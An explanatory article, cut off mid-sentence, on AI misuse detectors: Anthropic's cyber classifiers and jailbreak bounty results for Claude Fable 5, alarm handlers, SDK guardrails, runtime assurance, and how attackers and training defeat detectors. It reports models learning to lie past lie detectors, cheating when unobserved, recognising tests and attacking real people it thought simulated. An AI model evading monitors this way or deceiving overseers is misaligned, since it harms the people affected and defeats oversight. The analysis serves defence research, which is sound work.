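The final system's flag rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% from Anthropic's newer implementation of the 2025 study's two-classifier design. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, but that is measured from the 2025 study's original 0.38%, which is a less fair comparison because the study used other rules and another model. The two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking anything.

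### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic extended the design to cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that works with the probe to decide whether to block a flagged conversation. Most blocked requests go to a weaker model (covered in the section on what should happen after an alarm).

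An attack on a computer system can take an agent hundreds of steps, so Anthropic weighted the training data toward long tasks. In one test of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. They took an average of 27 turns to do so, and by then an agent could have read a good deal of the target's code.

Anthropic also had several groups try to evade the safeguards. Some of them attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards.

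| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One exploit for the Firefox browser and some simpler tasks |
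| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got the furthest with Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably to the end. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warned that the time it took does not measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

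Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that outside participants in a bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Participants also couldn't automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers with API access can do both.

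Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind the conversation and had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5.4% of short hacking tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards, according to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic says that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

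Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. The UK institute needed only hours to develop a new one that did. A block rate on known attacks therefore reveals little about how long the safeguards will hold against a skilled attacker. (Attacks designed for a particular detector come up under what happens when someone tries to defeat it.)

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it doesn't claim they are unbreakable. It wants any remaining jailbreak to take enough time and resources that Anthropic can notice and fix it before anyone uses it widely.

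### Challenges after the release

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. But the security writer Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days.

Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

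Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The company had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique only got requests within that margin through. This is a good argument that the bypass could do little harm, but the tripwire still failed, since the classifiers let through requests that Anthropic had meant them to block.

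Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms on routine programming. The company reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a serious jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, developed with Amazon and other companies. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability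 would have rated highly in December 2021, before other tools could find it, and would rate 0 now. The scale could help companies decide what to fix first, but a low rating doesn't show that a detector worked, because a detector can fail completely on an attack that rates 0.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor, again lists additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. This time the UK institute did not get the model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still find weaknesses, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

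## What should happen after an alarm?

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker model usually answers it. The server could also refuse, wait for the user, ask a reviewer, undo recent steps and try again, or only record the event. The choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm and on how much harm may already have happened by the time a true alarm fires.

| Handler | Cost of a false alarm | Harm it may not prevent |
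|---|---|---|
| Log only | Someone's time to read the log | All of it |
| Block | No answer | Text already sent, actions already taken |
| Fall back to a weaker model | A worse answer | The same, plus whatever the weaker model can do |
| Pause for the user | A delay and a decision | The same as a block, plus anything a malicious user then approves |
| Ask a reviewer | A longer delay and the reviewer's time | Little, if the pause comes before the action |
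| Undo and retry | Lost work and extra compute | Anything irreversible |

Logging suits a detector on trial, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment. Blocking makes sense where even a weaker model's help would be dangerous.

False alarms disrupt work much less when the system falls back to a weaker model instead of blocking the request. In a test of coding tasks in a command-line terminal, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts set off a safeguard and continued on Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for the same model without the extra safeguards. If the server had blocked the attempts that set off a safeguard and they had scored zero, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%. However, fallback limits harm only to the extent that the weaker model is less dangerous.

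A system can pause after an alarm and let the user decide what to do next. If users of Anthropic's apps turn off automatic model switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers that flag messages also read files, search results and stored memories, so something the user never typed can trigger them. An honest user may know which file to remove, but a pause also gives an attacker a chance to reword the request.

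### Undoing an agent's actions

Databases have long used transactions to undo unfinished work. A transaction groups several changes, and the database either makes them all permanent or discards them all. Engineers can give an agent a similar way to undo its work by saving a snapshot of its files before each risky stage.

Suppose an agent is cleaning up customer records. The software takes a snapshot of the records at step 10, the agent emails 200 customers at step 14, and an alarm fires at step 17. Restoring the snapshot repairs the records, but the emails stay in the customers' inboxes. If a colleague edited the same records after step 10, restoring the snapshot also erases her work.

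Some actions can't be undone, only compensated for with a correction, a refund or a new password, so it is safer to delay them. The software could hold the emails in an outbox until the checks have finished. This would prevent the harm if the alarm was true and delay the emails by a few minutes if it was false.

Retrying also requires changing something, because the same model may well fail again on the same input. The conversation history may need cleaning up too. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to its Guardrails library, recommends adding a message to the history only after it passes the checks. Otherwise the program resends the blocked message to the model on every later turn.

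### An exception in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, has the closest counterpart to a Python exception. A developer writes a guardrail, a function that checks an input or output and returns a true-or-false value called `tripwireTriggered`. If the value is true, the SDK raises a named exception and halts the run. The developer's program can catch it:

```python
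try:
    result = await Runner.run(agent, message)
except InputGuardrailTripwireTriggered:
    show("This request was blocked.")
```

The exception may come too late. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the input check runs in parallel with the agent by default, which saves time but means the agent may already have used tools when the check finishes. If the check takes 800 milliseconds and the agent deletes a file after 500, the run halts 300 milliseconds after the deletion. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the check, which in this example adds 800 milliseconds to every request.

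Guardrails also leave gaps. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain and an output guardrail only for the last, so neither checks a malicious instruction that an agent in the middle reads on a web page. Tool guardrails run before or after each call to a tool the developer has defined. They can raise an exception, or skip the call and give the agent a message such as "remove the password first" so it can correct itself. But they don't cover the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files, which can do some of the worst damage.

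OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a developer can require human approval for risky actions. The SDK pauses before the tool runs and saves the state of the run. A person can approve or reject the call hours later, and the same run then continues. This is resumption, the option that the designers of C++ rejected. The approval step needs no detector, because the developer marks the tool in advance, but someone then has to review every use of that tool, including the harmless ones.

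A guardrail is ordinary code and can have bugs. As of March 2026, an example in the SDK's documentation had its condition reversed, so a guardrail meant to stop maths homework would have let it through and tripped on everything else. The example in *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition.

### A refusal in Anthropic's API

Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, returns a refusal as a normal response. Suppose a security engineer asks Fable 5 to write a demonstration exploit for a bug in her own company's server, and a classifier flags the request before the model has written anything. Her program receives HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, with no text, the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The program has to look for the refusal:

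```python
if response.stop_reason == "refusal":
    show("This request was declined.")
```

The API does not switch models by default, so the engineer sets Opus 4.8 as the fallback. When she sends the request again, the API gets the refusal from Fable 5 and then runs the request on Opus 4.8 within the same call. She gets one response, which names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered and contains a marker with the reason for the switch.

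If the classifier fires halfway through an answer and the user is streaming (receiving the text as the model writes it), the text already received stays valid and Opus 4.8 continues from it. If the user isn't streaming, the API leaves out Fable 5's partial answer and Opus 4.8 starts again from the beginning. When the alarm is true, starting again is safer, because the user never receives the flagged text and the weaker model can't build on it.

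The partial answer may also include a call to a tool on the engineer's own computer. Anthropic tells engineers to drop that call from the conversation before the next turn. Dropping it doesn't undo anything the tool has done.

The engineer then asks a harmless follow-up question. For about an hour, the API keeps a record of which model answered and tries to send later turns in the conversation straight to Opus 4.8. These responses have no marker, because no model refused on that turn, so her program has to check the model's name or the usage record. This avoids predictable refusals, but one false alarm can leave her with a weaker model for the rest of the conversation.

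If Opus 4.8 is overloaded when Fable 5 refuses, the API doesn't attempt the fallback. It returns the refusal and the name of a model to try directly. If Fable 5 itself is overloaded, the API returns an ordinary error without trying the fallback, since only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch. At a busy hour, the same request could therefore lead to a weaker answer, a refusal or an error, depending on which model is short of capacity. A company that relies on fallback has to reserve enough capacity on the second model as well.

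### Exceptions or return codes?

Anthropic's stop reason is a return code, with the usual weakness that a program can ignore it. If the refusal comes before any text, a program that doesn't check the stop reason will probably crash when it looks for the first paragraph. A refusal halfway through is worse, because a program that summarises contracts without checking the stop reason would save half a summary as if it were complete. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text in such cases.

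The operator may not notice either, because monitoring that counts HTTP errors does not count refusals. In a batch of requests, a refused item still has the status "succeeded". Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two counts diverge.

The return code is defensible because the server has not malfunctioned, and many programs automatically resend a request after a server error, which would usually produce another refusal here. But a client library could receive the successful response and still raise an exception in the developer's program. Anthropic's own retry software instead returns the last refusal when every model on its list has declined.

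OpenAI's Guardrails library, which is separate from the Agents SDK, offers both styles. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, it raises an exception by default, but a developer can set `suppress_tripwire` to get a list of results to check instead. Raising an exception seems the better default for a safety alarm, because the program stops if the programmer forgets to handle the alarm, whereas a list of results is easy to ignore.

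### When the check itself fails

If a check in the Guardrails library can't run, for instance because the configuration names a model that doesn't exist, the library by default reports that the tripwire did not fire and lets the request through. The program therefore gets the same result from a broken check as from one that found nothing wrong. A stricter setting, `raise_guardrail_errors`, raises an exception instead.

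OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe", which is confusing because engineers normally use that term for equipment that goes into a safe state when it breaks, such as a railway signal that turns red. The default fails open, while the stricter setting, which OpenAI calls "fail-secure", fails closed.

Failing open can look sensible on average. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the check breaks down on 0.1% of requests at random. Failing open lets about 1,000 requests a day through unchecked, including about one harmful request every ten days. Failing closed turns away about 1,000 harmless requests a day.

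The calculation holds only if the breakdowns are random. A misspelled model name breaks the check on every request, and an attacker who finds an input that crashes the check can reuse it every time. This makes failing open a poor choice for anything that people have a reason to attack. For agents doing cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. A developer could also fail closed only for irreversible actions and let the agent keep reading files while the check is down.

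### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

All of these handlers tell the user or the developer's program that something has happened, but Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a safeguard that didn't. It applied to requests for help with developing leading language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the original system card, which Anthropic has since revised. In it, Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would be invisible and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make the model less effective by altering the prompt, adding vectors to its activations or applying a small set of extra parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

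The company said it worried that Fable 5 could speed up rival developers whose systems would pose similar risks, perhaps without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also stop people who ignore the terms.

Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, gave the strongest objection. Ready trains small ranking and search models for a travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, opposed the restriction itself. He argued that the company with the best model should give up using it for frontier AI work and let everyone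 else have access, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. (That article describes the hidden safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, which the original system card had ruled out.)

Anthropic reversed course within two days and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. In a later post, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff".

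The engineering argument is sound but incomplete. A refusal does help an attacker locate the boundary, but hiding the alarm makes a false one more harmful, because a deliberately weakened answer can ruin whatever the user builds with it, whereas a refusal only leaves them without an answer. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim that they were rare.

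Deliberately weakening a model without side effects was also hard. Anthropic reports in its system card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by signs of apparent distress. The company also reports that the released version did not increase those signs.

The reversal changed only the restriction's visibility, and the restriction itself remains in force. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work fully legitimate and the original handling a serious mistake. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic has also defended it on national-security grounds, as a way to protect the lead of the US and its allies in chips and the software that runs them.

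### Simplex: a verified controller takes over

Control engineers have a handler with a much stronger guarantee, called runtime assurance. A monitor watches an unverified controller, and a backup takes over when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a case in which the controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

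The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains its principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. The wrapper then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

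An aircraft's computer can check whether the backup controller could still save the aircraft after a steering command, even though it usually can't check in this way whether the command is correct. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit now, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car going 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

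For a car with speed v, braking deceleration a and distance d to the wall, the recoverable states are those with

d ≥ v² / 2a

At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose it is 27 metres from the wall and the decision module, the component that chooses between the controllers, checks every tenth of a second. If the complex controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check, the car will then be 25.0 metres from the wall and need 25.8 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the brakes now, while the car can still stop in time. The module's threshold comes from physics and the length of the time step, whereas a probe's threshold comes from test data.

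Engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the proof, because the guarantee doesn't depend on that controller. The guarantee still depends on the rest of the system, and Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs in time. If an operating system crash also stops the backup or the decision module, the original Simplex design fails open, in the terms used for software checks. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the design then no longer provides any protection.

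### What a language model lacks

Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 resembles Simplex, which has a complex component, a monitor and a simpler replacement. But Opus 4.8 is also a large neural network, and nobody has verified it.

A fixed refusal message is simple enough to verify, but refusing isn't always safe. The model with circuit breakers refused to advise a Covid patient who was struggling to breathe, which could have done harm. Stopping an agent can also be dangerous, for instance when it has moved half of a hospital's records to a new system and staff can't use either copy.

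The lack of a verified backup might not by itself prevent a safe response to an alarm. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, groups of simulated F-16s provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands. This worked because "collision" has an exact definition and aircraft motion follows known equations.

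Two numbers determine whether the car can still stop, but language models have no equivalent test for most of the harms that matter. For example, no known formula determines whether a conversation about chemistry can still end safely, so the decision module is a fallible classifier. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety methods to language-model agents as an open question.

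Simplex is also supposed to let engineers replace the complex component without making a new safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems doesn't allow this. Anthropic's probes don't allow it either, because engineers have to re-test them whenever the guarded model changes.

Some recent proposals keep the separation between the model and the checker but lack the guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) places a gate between an agent and the cloud servers it manages, but whether a change does what it should remains probabilistic. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, can do better on some tasks because verified tools already exist for them. It puts a rules engine between its learned agents and components such as a validated solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm.

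Developers can get a similar guarantee for the parts of an agent's work that have exact limits. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds only through a program that caps them at £100 each and £1,000 a day and passes anything larger to an employee. If the program is correct and the agent has no other way to move money, wrong refunds can't cost the company more than £1,000 a day without an employee's approval, even if an attacker has complete control of the model. The cap can't stop the agent from refunding the wrong customers, so catching those refunds still requires a detector, which can make mistakes.

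## What happens when someone tries to defeat the detector?

A detector's error rates hold for cases like those in its test data. Real cases can differ from these for three reasons, and only the first requires someone who wants the detector to fail. First, users search for inputs that the detector misses. Second, training can reward a model for not triggering the detector. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave differently there than in ordinary use, so the developer validates the detector on unrepresentative behaviour.

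### Users who look for a way through

A developer has to choose a detector and a threshold before an attacker chooses an input. Suppose her detector catches 990 of 1,000 known attacks, a detection rate of 99%. An attacker who finds one of the ten it misses can use that one every time, so the detection rate against him is zero.

Let A be the set of all inputs that would get a harmful answer from the model, s(x) the detector's score and t the threshold. Her test estimates how often s(x) > t for a sample of A. The attacker needs only

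min s(x) ≤ t, with the minimum over all x in A.

A larger sample of the same kind gives her a more precise average and tells her little about the minimum.

The attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. An attacker who learns from his failures should do better. In principle, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in a million. Refusals are never that informative, but he can still learn from a visible one, which was part of Anthropic's reason for hiding a safeguard in Fable 5. When an attack succeeds, no alarm fires, so the developer may learn nothing from it.

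Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem first. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, proposed in seven papers, that looked for traces of such alterations. They defeated all ten, with or without access to the detector's internals. Many of the detectors missed altered images even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use. Adversarial images could be made without the properties that researchers had thought were intrinsic to them.

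In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

### How to measure robustness

Those near-zero figures came largely from fixed lists of known attacks or from general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. A fixed list measures how well the defence does on average, but an attacker looks for the case where it does worst. The listed attacks worked against earlier models and were invented before the defence existed, so they weren't designed to get around it. If the developer trained her detector on the same public list, the test partly measures memorisation. Fable 5 blocked every public jailbreak in one test, but government testers made a new one within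 hours.

A better measure is the effort an attacker needs to succeed once. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. A detector that lowers p from 1% to 0.1% raises the block rate only from 99% to 99.9%, but it raises the expected number of attempts from 100 to 1,000.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported robustness in this way. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way, and a block rate could hardly have shown both this and the increase in time.

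The measure should include the hours spent by testers who fail. Suppose five teams get 40 hours each, and two of them succeed, after 10 and 30 hours. The successful teams averaged 20 hours, but all five teams spent 160 hours in total, or 80 hours per success. The second figure is the better estimate if the chance of success is the same in every hour. If nobody succeeds in n independent attempts, the success rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 2,000 failures, a success rate of 0.15% remains plausible, and at that rate an attacker with 2,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

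The effort needed to defeat a detector also depends on the attacker. An expert who already has tools from working on an earlier model will be faster than a newcomer, and once someone publishes a working attack, the next person may need only a minute to use it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left effort out of their study. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, as security researchers usually do, and argued that a defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster is not secure in the way cryptography is.

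That is the right standard for a model anyone can download, because attackers can practise on their own machines for as long as they like. It seems too strict for a hosted service. A company that can see its traffic may be able to close an attacker's account well before the day is over, so most of a detector's value to that company is in raising the work needed to defeat it from ten minutes to ten days.

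### Training that rewards a quiet alarm

Suppose lying raises two coordinates of a model's activation from 0 to 3, and a probe reads only the first, raising an alarm when it exceeds 2. The developer penalises the model in training whenever the alarm fires. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer lying or by lying with activations of (1, 3), which the probe misses. The penalty doesn't favour one over the other, so the result depends on which change training reaches first.

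This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the example, the signal has only moved to the second coordinate, where a new probe could read it. If training also lowered that coordinate, there might be nothing left for a probe to read.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) measured when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They built 65,000 examples in which a user asks an assistant about facts in its prompt, which are often awkward. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the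 rest. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. This scoring imitates reviewers who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it.

If the detector catches a share d of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d,

which beats the truth only when d is below one third. By this reckoning, even a mediocre detector should make honesty pay. It did not. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers during training and learned from their scores, a method called GRPO, it lied in more than 85% of its answers whenever the detection rate was below about 70%. The model had no need to lie indiscriminately. It could learn which lies got through, and those earned 2 points each, however good the detector was on average.

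A second method, DPO, trains the model on a fixed set of paired answers and gives it much less opportunity to experiment. The results below cover three of the trained models.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The results also depended on how far the model could drift from its starting point. When the detection rate was about 70%, a model with a strong penalty for drifting almost never lied, while with a weak penalty about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, the model gave every answer in the same stock form.

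Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the activations of the original model, which training did not change. The trained model therefore could not hide a lie by changing its own activations, but it still evaded the detector through wording alone. Most lies from the 57% model scored just under the threshold, but many still scored well above the truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught those lies but also flagged more harmless answers.

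A lower threshold is more practical in training than in a chatbot, because a false alarm in this set-up leads to just one extra check by a careful reviewer. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increased the detection rate from about 68% to 91%. It is unclear whether the result holds for leading models. Cundy and Gleave note that developers now use weaker penalties for drift, and they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

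In another experiment, training against a probe left the signal largely intact. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma 3 1B write five replies to each of 10,000 hostile comments, then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer the least toxic of the five to the most toxic. They picked each pair using either a text classifier or probes. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. Afterwards, the researchers tested probes they had not used in the training and new ones trained on the fine-tuned model.

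| Judge during training | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The signal faded most in the model that wasn't trained against any probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell good replies from bad ones by a probe's scores leads the model to keep whatever the probe reads. This explanation is a guess, and the experiment is small, with one training run per condition and toxicity rates from 100 prompts, so a gap of three or four replies may be due to chance. Still, the first row is a warning to developers that ordinary safety training can weaken a probe even if nobody trains against it.

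Adding the probe's score to the training loss worked less well. Training on toxic comments raised the model's share of toxic replies to 38% without this penalty and 35% with it. The probes used in the loss became slightly less accurate, which suggests that the model learned to evade them to a small degree, and retraining them restored most of the lost accuracy. Wehner and Fritz also cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which reinforcement learning taught models to evade plain linear probes but not attention probes or probes that take a maximum over tokens.

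*Features as Rewards* (2026) builds on the method. During training, one probe flags a possible hallucination, the model reconsiders the passage, and other probes score whether it retracted or corrected the claim. These reward probes come from the model as it was before training, which is meant to let them run on the trained model too.

A developer can end up selecting for models that evade the detector even if the detector isn't part of the training objective. Suppose she trains a model, checks it with an alarm that catches 90% of bad models, and starts again whenever the alarm fires. If every model she trains is bad, the chance that one passes within ten tries and she releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

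### Models that recognise a test

To test whether a detector catches sabotage, a tester usually has to stage an opportunity for the model to commit it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that can recognise such a test may behave differently than it would in deployment, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. In one test reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues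 conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without harm if it then acts as it would have anyway. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's activations, and a judging model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judging model found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The objection is fair, because readers need to know the direction to tell whether the audit makes the model look too good.

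One direct test is to change the cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered a tempting shortcut and added one line at the start, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so its good record on staged temptations did not extend to an unplanned one.

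The first problem in testing a detector is a shortage of true cases. Collecting 100 examples of cheating takes about 290 runs if the model cheats in 34% of them, and about 1,430 if it cheats in 7%. The remaining examples may also be the wrong ones. Suppose a tester collects 100 cases of misbehaviour and can tell from the model's activations whether it took the situation for a test.

| | Cases | Caught | Detection rate |
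|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model recognised the test | 90 | 86 | 96% |
| Model did not | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90% |

She would report a detection rate of 90%. If the deployed model usually believes its situation is real, the relevant rate is 40%. That estimate is based on only ten cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

A developer can easily create a gap like this by accident when training a probe. If every harmful example in the training data is staged and every harmless one comes from real traffic, the probe can do well by detecting whether the model represents its situation as a test, just as a probe can learn to measure length. It would then miss misbehaviour in real traffic and flag harmless behaviour in tests. The developer could expose this error with little effort by adding staged scenarios in which the model behaves well.

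A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the scene as a simulation. A detector's test set should include such cases too, because a tester who discarded them as role-play would have discarded the attempted attack on real people.

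Staged tests are still useful, mainly for rejecting detectors, because a detector that misses staged misbehaviour is unlikely to do better on real misbehaviour. Passing a staged test is much weaker evidence that a detector works, and evaluators have run into the limits of such evidence. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

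Developers can supplement staged cases with real ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents are not staged, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Audits of ordinary traffic can find the rest, but they require reading a great deal of harmless material.

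### Which defences help?

Combining detectors helps to the extent that they miss different things. If two detectors each miss a share m of attacks and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss a share

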